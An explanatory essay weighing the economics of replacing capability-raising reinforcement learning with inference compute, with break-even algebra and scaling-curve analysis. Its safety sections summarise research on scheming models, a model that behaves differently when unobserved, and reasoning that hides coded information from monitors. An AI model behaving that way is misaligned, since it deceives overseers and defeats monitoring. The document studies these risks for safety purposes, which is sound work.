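# Economic pressure against replacing reinforcement learning with inference compute

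## Why some researchers want less reinforcement learning, and the cost objection

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training method in which a program scores a model's outputs and then changes the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Since about 2024, the companies that build large language models have used it heavily to make their models better at mathematics, programming and long tasks. Some AI safety researchers would prefer to get the same ability from ordinary language-model training plus extra computation each time someone uses the model, because they think RL makes a model more likely to pretend to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A common objection is that this approach would cost more to run and would lose out in the market, since a company pays for training once but pays for the extra computation on every query.

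### One maths question, several kinds of model

A mathematics competition might ask for the last three digits of 7⁹⁹⁹. The number has 845 digits, but we can find the last three without computing the rest. 7²⁰ ends in 001, so 7¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals (7²⁰)⁵⁰, also ends in 001. Multiplying 7⁹⁹⁹ by 7 must therefore give a number ending in 001, and since 7 × 143 = 1001, the answer is 143.

Every large language model starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a neural network's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Given the question about 7⁹⁹⁹, a base model might write out a solution, because the web has many worked solutions. It might also write a second exam question, or a three-digit number that only looks plausible. Suppose it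 answers 143 in 5 of 100 attempts.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. People compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answers they will prefer, and RL then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. After this, the model reliably tries to answer the question and sets out its reply clearly. The usual view is that RLHF does not make it much better at number theory, which is why many people who object to RL make an exception for RLHF.

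RL meant to raise capability uses a different signal. The model attempts the problem many times, a program checks whether each final answer is 143 without grading the reasoning, and training makes the token sequences that ended in 143 more likely. After training on a large number of problems with checkable answers, the model reasons at length, tries another approach when the first one stalls, and gets 143 nearly every time.

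A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and use more inference compute, which is the compute used to run the model. The system can reason at greater length, or it can make many attempts and choose among them. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4 per cent, though the developer still needs a way to identify the right answer. OpenAI published charts of both approaches when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The charts, which the philosopher Toby Ord reproduces in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), show o1's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rising with both the compute OpenAI used for RL and the compute used on each question. Both charts have logarithmic scales, so each further gain in accuracy requires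 multiplying the compute.

A low-RL design is a system that gets its ability from pretraining and inference compute, with little or no RL that raises capability. It can still use RLHF.

### Why training on outcomes might select for schemers

Some researchers worry that when reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, it strengthens whatever process produced that answer. This hardly matters for simple arithmetic, but when an agent spends a day on a software project, many different motives could lead to a high score, and the score does not show which one did.

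One of those motives is scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned in order to gain or keep the means to pursue other goals. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argues that performing well in training may be a good way for an AI to gain power later. If so, a very wide range of goals would motivate good performance, while the honest goals that fit with it are much more specific. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its own situation, if developers train it by pretraining and RLHF on varied, long, real-world tasks. That recipe already includes some RL, and Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely enough to cover other training signals, so the argument is not specific to capability-raising RL. Carlsmith does treat long tasks as a particular concern, and suggests that training on shorter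 ones might reduce the risk.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, come closer to explaining why the amount of RL should matter. They imagine a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a second model. Some of the tests are wrong, so an agent that only wants to do what the developer asked will lose reward that an agent motivated by reward itself would collect. A scheming agent, which wants something distant such as a world with more paperclips, will also collect that reward if it works out that it has to get through training with its influence intact to achieve its goal. A collection of narrow habits can score just as well, so scheming is only one of the outcomes this training favours. Pretraining counteracts these pressures because a model that has learned to imitate human text starts with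 human-like tendencies. Mallen and Shlegeris think current models still stay fairly close to those tendencies, partly because many of the exploits that RL would have rewarded never came up in training. They expect pretraining's influence to weaken as developers optimise harder.

Experiments partly support the worry. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave an openly available model several traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce, including a drive to help as many people as possible and knowledge of how oversight works. They then trained it with RL, rewarding good work and obedience to a company policy. The reward did not favour behaving differently when unobserved, yet the gap between the model's observed and unobserved behaviour grew. Control models without the planted traits mostly did not develop such a gap. RL amplified a tendency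 that earlier training had produced, so cutting back on RL would reduce the amplification but might leave the tendency in place.

There is also evidence on the other side. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that the written reasoning of the RL-trained models it covers contains no traces of scheming in regular training environments. This is true even of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developer put no pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. The essay attributes this partly to the mostly benign habits that models learn from human text. Carlsmith thinks RL could also work against schemers, because a schemer has to spend effort figuring out how good performance serves its long-term aim, and that effort may lower its reward.

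The case for less reinforcement learning (RL) is about risk under uncertainty, and people who accept it differ on how far to go. Steven Byrnes, who wrote *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, opposes building artificial general intelligence (AGI) with RL and search until someone has a much better plan for making it friendly. Others would avoid only the most open-ended kinds of RL.

### Brandes's proposal

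Nadav Brandes argued for low-RL systems in two forum essays. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (Brandes, 2023) proposed treating a single call to a language model as the smallest unit of thought and building ability by linking many calls. For the question about 7⁹⁹⁹, one call might list possible approaches, another might find the last digits of small powers of 7, and a third might look for mistakes. An ordinary program would pass text from one call to the next.

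Brandes thought this safer because the text that passes between calls is in English, so a person can read samples of it, and a separately trained model can read all of it and flag any step that does not follow from the one before. A hostile plan would have to appear in that text or fit inside a single call. If it fit inside a single call, the model would also have to leave an innocent-looking coded message for later calls to act on, and next-token training does not reward learning to do that. Brandes also expected such systems to stay closer to human ability. A program that learns chess by imitating human moves ends up weaker than DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing to win and for which human level had no special significance.

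The 2023 essay also made an economic prediction. Brandes saw a good chance that chaining calls to existing models would advance faster than training better ones, because anyone can chain calls but only a handful of companies can train a better model. Commercial developers did build on chaining, but they also kept improving the underlying models.

By December 2024, OpenAI had released o1 and reported results for its successor, o3. Brandes (2024) restated the argument in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, with RL as the main target. The argument depends on how training assigns credit. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and each prediction is scored separately. Under RL, the reward for a whole answer is applied to every token in it, so training favours early tokens that set up a good result later. Brandes thinks this trains models to plan ahead,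 and fears that they could learn strategic deception as well. Rewarding only the end result also makes the written reasoning less trustworthy, because the reasoning can come to carry information that helps the model but means nothing to a human reader.

Brandes objects to what the essay calls "open-ended RL", which rewards a model for solving hard problems. The objection does not extend to RLHF or to elaborate systems made of many model calls. In a footnote, Brandes conceded having perhaps been too optimistic about how much commercial effort would go into building better systems without stronger models.

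### The replies

Seth Herd, who works on aligning agents made from language models, agreed with nearly all of this in the comments on Brandes's essay but thought it would make no difference. Herd saw "approximately a 0% chance humanity will stop at pure language models", expected OpenAI to carry on unless legislation stopped it, and thought the argument against RL was too weak to persuade legislators or the public. Herd also argued that people want systems that do their work for them, and that a capable model needs little more than a standing instruction and some tools to become an agent. In Herd's view, RL that rewards correct answers to set questions is milder than RL that rewards getting things done in the world. Brandes accepted the distinction but expected the second kind to become common soon, and argued that people should settle which path is safer before asking what is politically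 possible.

Another commenter, a machine-learning researcher, disputed the safety claim. For any given level of ability, this researcher would prefer a weaker text generator with RL-trained visible reasoning to a stronger one that works everything out internally. The researcher imagined two models learning modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders that the 7⁹⁹⁹ question also uses. The large model learns to give the answer at once. The small model cannot, so RL rewards it for writing out steps that lead to the right answer, until it does as well as the large one. Only the small model gives an overseer written steps to read. The overseer can also alter a step and see whether the answer gets worse, which shows whether the model relies on what it writes, and can paraphrase the text from time to time to remove any hidden code.

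Brandes answered that a developer can have visible reasoning without open-ended RL. The researcher doubted this, arguing that a model trained on web text is poor at keeping up a long chain of reasoning, so chains of plain language-model calls would never be very good at solving problems. Brandes agreed that they would be much weaker and that incentives would push developers towards RL, but called the weakness "a feature, not a bug", saying that slower progress would be good for society. The researcher was asking which of two equally able systems is easier to oversee, but Brandes would not assume equal ability, because the first priority was to keep ability below a dangerous level.

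The case for RL-trained visible reasoning also depends on developers keeping that reasoning honest, which has proved difficult. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, at first expected RL on written reasoning to be mildly good for safety because it would reward sound steps. Kidd later added a note to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (2025) withdrawing that view and calling more RL on reasoning a negative for safety. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) covers a mistake in some of OpenAI's RL training, where the grading models could see the reasoning of the model being trained. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. Such grading may teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's own analysis, which included evidence that the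 reasoning was still usable for monitoring.

Brandes's concession matters more to the economic question than the disagreement does. If a low-RL system is weaker at the same running cost, a developer who wants to match an RL-trained rival must either use a bigger base model, which would do more of the hidden computation the researcher feared, or buy more inference.

### The economic objection

Laid out as premises, the objection to buying more inference runs as follows.

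1. A developer pays to train a model once, however many queries the model goes on to answer.
2. Inference costs recur. Whatever extra computation a query needs, someone pays for it again at the next query.
3. RL reduces the inference compute needed to reach a given result.
4. Customers choose between AI systems on price, speed and quality.
5. If one developer holds back from RL, its rivals will not.

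A developer who trains capability into the weights can therefore sell the same result for less and deliver it sooner, so a developer who relies on extra inference will lose customers.

Premises 1 and 2 concern cost structure, and the evidence for them comes from cost theory and company accounts. Ord, writing for Forethought, compares the AI business to software, with high upfront spending and a low cost for each additional customer. Such firms gain by setting low prices and signing up as many customers as they can, so only a few tend to survive. Ord also notes that moving the next hundredfold increase in compute from pretraining to inference would disrupt this business model. The benefit of paying for training only once depends on how long a model stays on sale, because a developer that replaces its model after a few months has fewer queries over which to spread the training bill.

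Experiments can test whether RL saves inference compute (premise 3). Published scaling curves give estimates of how much inference compute a given amount of RL compute replaces, and sampling experiments test whether a base model can match an RL-trained one if it gets enough attempts. The premise is less obvious than it looks, because RL also trains models to reason at much greater length, which is expensive. Kidd reports that o3, at its highest compute setting, cost around $3,000 for a single task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. An RL-trained model can cost less than a base model for the same result, but its owner can still spend more overall by using it for harder tasks.

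The evidence on premise 4 includes prices, response times and customers' behaviour. Some buyers will pay for inference. Ord points out that OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference compute. Inference compute can also be adjusted for each query, unlike training compute. A system can use a thousand times the usual amount on a deep mathematical problem and the usual amount on everything else, so a low-RL design need not cost more on every query.

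Premise 5 is a prediction about competitors, and the best evidence is the record of which safety costs developers have accepted or refused. Herd's near-zero estimate is an informed opinion about that behaviour. A law or a binding agreement could make this premise false without affecting the other four.

### The alignment tax

People in the field call this cost an alignment tax, or safety tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry defines it as the extra cost of making sure an AI system is aligned, compared with the cost of building an unaligned alternative. "Cost" includes developers' time, additional compute and lost performance as well as money. At one extreme, the tax is zero because the aligned system does everything the unaligned one does at the same cost, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. The tax is prohibitive at the other extreme, where aligning the system makes it useless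 and developers must choose between an unaligned system and none.

A low-RL design could fall anywhere in that range, depending on the task. Suppose again that a base model reaches 143 in 5 attempts out of 100, while an RL-trained model gets there on its first. If a cheap check can recognise the right answer, the base model needs 20 attempts on average, so the tax is 19 extra attempts per question, assuming all attempts are equally long. If the base model succeeds half the time, the tax falls to one extra attempt. If it never writes 143, the tax is prohibitive because no amount of sampling will help. The machine-learning researcher expected roughly this result on problems that need long chains of reasoning. Waiting time matters too, because a customer may mind a slow answer more than an expensive one.

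Unlike the price of a safety test before release, this tax grows with sales because it applies to every query. A 2022 paper on RLHF by Ouyang and colleagues, quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, sought a method without such a tax because a tax encourages people to use models that are more capable but unaligned. Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of RLHF, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax, which EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry summarises. One is to get it paid, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making alignable methods cheaper or more capable. For a low-RL design, the first means finding customers, companies or governments willing to bear a higher running cost, and the second means reducing the inference needed to match RL.

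## When a one-off training cost beats a recurring inference cost

If the objection's first two premises hold, the savings on inference cover the one-off cost of training after some number of queries, which we can calculate with a few lines of algebra.

Suppose a developer can build either of two systems that do the same job equally well. The first has had capability-raising RL, at an extra cost of F dollars, and each query to it costs c dollars. The second has had no such training and needs m times as much inference to reach the same result, so each query costs mc dollars. Both systems need the same pretraining, so its cost drops out of the comparison. After N queries the developer has spent F + cN on the first system and mcN on the second. The two bills are equal when F = c(m − 1)N, which gives the break-even volume:

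N* = F / (c(m − 1))

The denominator is the money that RL saves on each query. Training costs less than buying inference only if the developer expects more than N* queries.

In an invented example, RL costs $100 million, a query to the trained model costs one cent, and the untrained model needs nine times as much inference. RL then saves eight cents a query, so it recovers its cost after 1.25 billion queries ($100 million divided by eight cents). The other rows of this table, also invented, change one number at a time.

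| Case | F | c | m | N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100 million | $0.01 | 9 | 1.25 billion |
| RL costs ten times as much | $1 billion | $0.01 | 9 | 12.5 billion |
| Queries cost a tenth as much | $100 million | $0.001 | 9 | 12.5 billion |
| Untrained model needs twice the inference | $100 million | $0.01 | 2 | 10 billion |
| Untrained model needs 10% more inference | $100 million | $0.01 | 1.1 | 100 billion |
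| Untrained model needs 101 times the inference | $100 million | $0.01 | 101 | 100 million |

The break-even volume is most sensitive to m when m is close to 1. Lowering m from 2 to 1.1 cuts the saving per query from one cent to a tenth of a cent, which multiplies the break-even volume by ten. If m is 1 or less, RL never pays for itself.

A low m is quite possible, because c includes the trained model's long reasoning. Suppose the trained model's answer is three times as long as one attempt by the base model, and the base model needs nine attempts. Then m is 3 rather than 9, and N* rises to 5 billion.

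In practice m also varies from query to query. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model of a system that draws many candidate answers and uses a reward model to choose among them. In that setting, extra inference beats extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. For a mixture of queries that cost the same on the trained model, the formula should use the average m, so a few very hard queries can determine which option is cheaper. If nine queries in ten need no extra inference and the tenth needs nine times as much, the average is 1.8 and N* is 12.5 billion. If 99 queries in a hundred need no extra inference and the last needs a thousand times as much, the average is about 11 and N* falls to 1 billion.

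### Compared with a real service

By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, it would pass the starting case's 1.25 billion queries in half a day.

That count is now probably low. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, and in November 2026 Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, put the number at 1.2 billion (IT之家, *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). If each user still sends as many messages, the total is about 4.3 billion a day. OpenAI has also found that people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Google's API, which other companies' programs use to call its models, handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).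 If a query took 1,000 tokens, another invented number, that would be 1.25 billion queries in about 39 minutes.

Many of these messages are easy enough for a base model with some RLHF to handle in a single attempt. But even if only one ChatGPT message in ten needed the ninefold inference, RL training would break even in five days at the 2025 volume.

For a given volume of queries, RL pays for itself when m exceeds 1 + F/(cN). At 2.5 billion queries a day, a year's volume is about 910 billion queries, which would cost $9.1 billion to serve with the trained model at one cent each. RL costing $100 million would pay for itself within the year if the untrained model needed just over 1 per cent more inference. RL costing $10 billion would need an m of about 2.1. At this scale, the training cost therefore raises the break-even value of m only slightly unless it approaches the cost of inference.

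The volume that counts is the model's total across all customers. A law firm that asks 10,000 questions a day would take more than 300 years to reach 1.25 billion on its own, but the developer it rents the model from serves many other customers whose questions also count toward the total.

### The same trade in pretraining

Developers have been making this kind of trade for years without RL. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 DeepMind paper, that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model at roughly 20 training tokens per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). Developers can also "overtrain" a smaller model on far more text than the rule recommends. Training then costs more than it needs to, but every later query is cheaper because the calculation uses fewer parameters.

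Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated when overtraining reduces total compute. They held model quality fixed and minimised the compute used for training and inference together, counting six arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token and two for each inference token. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens at inference can save 17 per cent of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. They concluded that developers expecting around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The similar break-even volume in the invented example is a coincidence.

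They also found that counting operations understates the cost of inference. Chips typically run at 40 to 60 per cent of their theoretical speed in training, but can drop to about 1 per cent when a model writes its answer, because it produces tokens one at a time. For a model with the quality of a 70-billion-parameter one, serving about 7 billion requests, following the Chinchilla rule wastes only 1.3 per cent of the compute but costs 36 per cent more money than the cheapest design. This strengthens the case for training. A low-RL system might recover some of the loss by generating many answers at once, since small batches are one reason the chips run so slowly.

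Overtraining has limits. The same researchers trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but more slowly than the Chinchilla formula predicts when fitted to ordinary training runs. Useful text is also scarce. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) cites Qwen2-0.5B, a small model trained on about 1,200 times the recommended amount of text, and notes that the supply of data limits how much further overtraining can go.

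Supporters of the economic objection could easily miss that high query volume favours one-off spending in general, not RL in particular. A developer who avoids RL can still put $100 million into longer pretraining and spread that cost over the same billions of queries.

A low-RL developer may have even more reason to overtrain a small model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked what kind of model to train if the plan is to sample from it many times. They gave each model the same inference budget per question, so smaller models got more attempts. On a set of simple reasoning questions, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters got about 27 attempts and found a correct answer 57.9 per cent of the time. A 901-million-parameter model trained with the same compute got about one attempt and scored 18.4 per cent. The smaller model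 scored higher on all eight tasks. These were tiny models on easy questions, and the score counts a success if any attempt is right, ignoring the work of identifying which one. Still, the result suggests that a developer who designs a low-RL system from the start could get a lower running cost than one who takes an existing base model and multiplies its running cost by m.

### Epoch AI's argument for similar spending

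The break-even formula treats training as a yes-or-no choice, but a developer can usually choose how much to train. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* considers that choice. It begins with a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token in training takes about three times as much compute as in inference. Training a model therefore took about as much compute as a year of inference, which seems an odd coincidence.

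Epoch AI explains that developers can exchange training compute for inference compute. As a rule of thumb, using ten times more training compute lets a model reach the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute. Suppose a laboratory spends 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ arithmetic operations) on training and 100 on inference. It could raise training to 10 and cut inference to 10. Users would notice no difference, and total compute would fall from 101 zettaFLOP to 20. Once the two are equal, shifting compute in either direction increases the total.

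The exchange need not be one for one. Let T be training compute and I be total inference compute, and suppose performance depends on Tᵃ × Iᵇ, where a and b measure how strongly each kind of compute affects performance. If the developer raises T by 1 per cent, performance goes up by about a per cent, so the developer can cut I by about a/b per cent and end up where it started. The extra training costs 1 per cent of T and the cut saves a/b per cent of I. It is worth continuing for as long as the saving is larger, which is until T equals (a/b) × I. Total cost is therefore lowest when

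T/I = a/b

Epoch AI considers a case where ten times more training compute cuts inference compute by a factor of 100, so that a/b is 2. With a total of 300 zettaFLOP, the best split is 200 on training and 100 on inference. A developer who starts at 150 each can raise training by about 26 per cent, cut inference by about 37 per cent, and get the same performance with a total of 283. The same step from 200 and 100 would raise the total to 315. The best split would put at least ten times as much compute into one as the other only if a/b were at least 10 or at most 0.1, and Epoch AI sees no evidence for values that extreme.

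The number of queries enters this result through I, which is the inference for each query multiplied by the number of queries. Suppose a and b are equal and the service grows a hundredfold. The cheapest response is to spend ten times as much on training and use a tenth as much inference on each query. Total inference also rises tenfold, so spending on training and inference stays equal. Growth still favors putting more capability into the weights, as the objection says, but training spending grows less than proportionally to the number of queries.

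The zettaFLOP example also shows roughly how much extra compute a limit on training would require. The plan with the lowest total uses 10 for training and 10 for inference. A developer who halves training needs 20 for inference, which raises the total from 20 to 25. Cutting training to a tenth brings the total to 101 again, about five times the minimum. So if this kind of trade holds for RL, moderate restraint could require fairly little extra compute, while near-abstinence could require a great deal.

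The rule of thumb may not hold for RL. It comes from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson, whose table of techniques covers overtraining, pruning (removing parts of a finished network), game-tree search, repeated sampling and chain of thought, but not RL on reasoning. The widest range in the table is for repeated sampling when answers are easy to check, where a million times more inference compute can replace a thousandfold reduction in training compute. When answers are hard to check, the limit is a tenfold reduction in training compute, which takes about 28 times more inference compute. The corresponding numbers for RL would have to be measured.

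Epoch AI thinks its conclusion is most likely to fail because developers run out of ways to save inference by training more. Inference might then still dominate a developer's costs. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), which solves a simplified learning problem exactly, adds another complication. The basic rule in that problem is to train until a little more training and a little more inference bring the same gain. But over part of the range, training also makes each further inference attempt more productive, so the best plan includes more training than this rule suggests.

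### What the simple formula leaves out

The break-even formula is simple because it omits several factors, some of which favour inference. One is a model's short life on the market. A service with 5 million queries a day would need 250 days to reach the break-even volume of 1.25 billion, so if its model lasts only six months, the RL never recovers its cost. ChatGPT's volume is so large that a short lifetime makes little difference unless F is in the billions.

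F should include the failed runs and experiments behind a successful RL run, which also favours inference. If three runs of equal cost fail for each success, F in the example is $400 million and N* is 5 billion. However, the comparison should count only the extra cost over the alternative, and a developer using little RL would have its own failed experiments in checking answers and linking model calls. RL compute is also expensive for what it delivers. Generating the attempts is itself inference, and Epoch AI's estimates of companies' training costs assume that chips run at 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in RL, against 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining. The developer pays for all this months before release but pays for inference later, when computing is usually cheaper.

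Demand is hard to predict, which again favours inference, at least at first. OpenAI reached a billion users in mid-2026, but had expected to get there earlier in the year, according to US media reports cited by CTV News. Suppose a new service has the costs from the starting case and an even chance of attracting either 500 million or 2.5 billion queries. Expected demand is 1.5 billion, which is above break-even, so training straight away costs $115 million on average, against $135 million for never training. But the developer could serve the first 250 million queries with extra inference, see how popular the service is, and train only if demand is high, which costs $95 million on average. However, the service would then be expensive to run, and perhaps slow, while it is trying to win customers.

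Training a model to cost less to run can also increase demand for it. The developer can charge a lower price and attract more queries, and the training saves money on each one. Sardana and colleagues similarly note that, of two equally good models, the smaller may attract more use because it answers sooner.

Of the factors the formula omits, limited chip capacity could hurt a low-RL service most. The formula assumes that a developer can always buy more inference at c. When every chip is busy, giving one customer nine times the inference means turning away eight other queries of ordinary size, so the chip time costs the developer the revenue from those queries. If each would have brought in three cents, c is in effect three cents and N* drops from 1.25 billion to about 420 million. This favors training, but only if the shortage affects inference more than training. An RL run uses chips too,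 and if it also displaces paying customers, F rises by the same factor as c and N* does not change. The effect is strongest for a developer that trained before the shortage began, or that can train when few customers are online.

### Where extra inference is cheaper

The clearest exception is a small number of valuable queries. Suppose 5,000 research questions would cost $10 each to answer with a trained model, while an untrained model would need a thousand times the inference, or $10,000 per question. RL breaks even at about 10,000 questions, so for 5,000 it is cheaper to skip the RL and pay for the extra inference. The answers still have to be worth $10,000 each, as a promising drug target might be to a pharmaceutical company.

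This exception applies only if the RL training itself would serve a low volume of queries. If a developer has already trained a general model for a mass market and that model handles the research questions well, F is already spent, and the research group saves nothing by avoiding RL. The exception therefore covers specialised work that would need a separate round of RL, and organisations that have decided against a mass-market RL model for other reasons.

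Models that stay inside a laboratory are the other candidate. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the consequences of inference scaling depend on whether companies use the extra compute to serve outside customers or as part of training within the lab. An internal system has no customers comparing its price with a rival's. If 1,000 researchers each sent it 200 queries a day, they would take about 17 years to reach 1.25 billion queries.

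Internal use can be large, though. A laboratory running 100,000 software agents, each making 10,000 model calls a day, would make a billion calls daily and break even in a little over a day without any outside customers. The exception therefore applies to a few researchers consulting an expensive system on hard problems, but not to a laboratory that wants to automate most of its own work.

### What the arithmetic can settle

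Given F, c and m, the formula shows which system is cheaper, and at the volume of a service like ChatGPT the answer stays the same even if the estimate of F is far off. If m is 9 for all queries, no plausibly short model lifetime or series of failed training runs would make the low-RL design cheaper, because it would cost an extra $200 million a day at 2.5 billion daily queries.

But m is an input that the algebra can't supply, and if the base model never finds the answer, no such m exists. Epoch AI's version has a similar limitation. If RL compute is a separate factor in the product, predicted performance falls to zero when RL compute does, yet base models can clearly do some tasks without RL. A rule of that form might describe a developer halving its RL compute, but not eliminating it.

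We also can't predict what a company will do from a higher cost alone. That depends on its profit margins and on how much its customers care about a few extra cents, which can only be learned from actual prices and accounts. A cost nine times as high could make a free chatbot too expensive to run, but barely matter to a company that pays a penny to check a contract worth millions.

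## What published scaling curves say about trading reinforcement learning for inference

The break-even formula depends heavily on m, the multiple of inference that a system with less RL needs to match one with more. No company has published a figure for m, but in October 2025 Ord estimated something close to it in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using charts that OpenAI had released with its reasoning models. The estimate is the increase in inference compute that gives the same gain as a given increase in RL compute.

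### Reading OpenAI's charts

One of the two charts from o1's launch plots accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. Compute is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. Each chart covers about two tenfold increases.

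On the inference chart, accuracy rises from roughly 20 to 80 per cent as compute grows a hundredfold, or about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Ord finds much the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on another version of AIME, and for several families of OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI puzzles. For some other combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy levels off before 80 per cent or rises more slowly.

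The RL chart is about half as steep. Increasing o1's RL compute a hundredfold raised its accuracy from about 33 to 66 per cent. At roughly that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times more compute. OpenAI's launch video for o3 included a longer curve, which covers three tenfold increases in RL compute for o1 and one more for o3. Accuracy on that version of AIME rises from about 26 to 88 per cent, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase.

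Ten times more RL adds about 15 points, while ten times more inference adds about 30. Because the scale is logarithmic, inference has to increase only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, to add 15 points. At Ord's rate, 10 times more RL adds about as many points as 3 times more inference, and 10,000 times more RL adds about as many as 100 times more inference.

Ord found no RL curves from OpenAI for other benchmarks, so the remaining checks compare finished models. If o3 had ten times as much RL as o1, it should match o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's comparison shows roughly that. GPT-5 likewise needs about a third as many tokens as o3 to do equally well on SWE-bench, which tests models on real software bugs, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

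The o3 comparison is better evidence than the GPT-5 one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) also puts the growth in RL compute from o1 to o3 at more than tenfold. Ord has no such figure for GPT-5 and says only that the result would fit another tenfold increase. RL is worth much less than Ord's rate implies if the real increase was a hundredfold, and more if it was threefold.

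*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, better pretraining cannot explain the token savings, but better training problems or a better RL algorithm might have produced them without extra compute.

### When more RL pays for itself

A tenfold increase in RL is worth only a threefold increase in inference, but it was a bargain at first because developers started with so little RL. Ord supposes that the step from o1 to o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, so the extra RL cost 9% as much as pretraining. In return, the developer needs only a third as much inference for the same results, which cuts its inference bill by two-thirds.

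The extra RL saves money overall if serving the model without it would cost, over the model's lifetime, more than about 13.5% of what pretraining cost, because two-thirds of that serving cost would then exceed 9% of the pretraining cost. Leading developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them, as Ord notes, so they easily met this condition.

The same calculation gives less favourable answers as RL grows. All the costs in this table are multiples of the cost of pretraining.

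| RL before and after | Extra training cost | Lifetime inference bill above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.135 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 13.5 |

Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. The increase saves money only if lifetime inference would otherwise cost more than 6.75 times what training has cost so far. A developer who expects to spend three times the pretraining cost on inference would therefore save money by raising RL from 0.1 to 1 times that cost, but not by raising it from 1 to 10 times.

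xAI may have reached that point by July 2025, when a chart in the launch video for its Grok 4 model suggested that RL compute had caught up with pretraining compute. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model, used only 3.75 per cent as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues.

Developers can also increase RL by less than tenfold. Doubling RL spending from one to two times the pretraining bill cuts inference spending by about 29 per cent, so it saves money overall if the lifetime inference bill would otherwise exceed about 3.4 times the pretraining bill. A very small increase saves money if the inference bill is more than twice what the developer has already spent on RL. Ord's rate therefore suggests that a developer should keep adding RL until it has spent half as much on RL as it expects to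 spend on inference.

### The cost of cutting back

Ord doesn't calculate what a low-RL design would cost, but the exchange rate makes it possible to do so. Let R be RL compute and I be lifetime inference compute, and assume that their effects on accuracy simply add up:

accuracy = constant + 15 log₁₀ R + 30 log₁₀ I = constant + 30 log₁₀(√R × I)

Two designs with the same value of √R × I then perform equally well. The cheapest design for a given value spends half as much on RL as on inference, because total cost is lowest when spending on each is proportional to its exponent (½ for R and 1 for I).

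A developer at that optimum spends 1 unit on RL and 2 on inference. If it halves its RL spending, it needs √2 times as much inference to reach the same accuracy, so inference rises to 2.83 and the total from 3 to 3.33, an increase of 11 per cent. With a tenth of the RL, inference rises to 6.32 and the total slightly more than doubles. With a hundredth, inference rises to 20 and the total is 6.7 times the original.

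Cutting RL spending moderately below the optimum adds little to the total cost, because the saving on RL almost covers the extra inference. After a deep cut, there is almost no RL spending left to save, and further cuts keep raising the inference bill.

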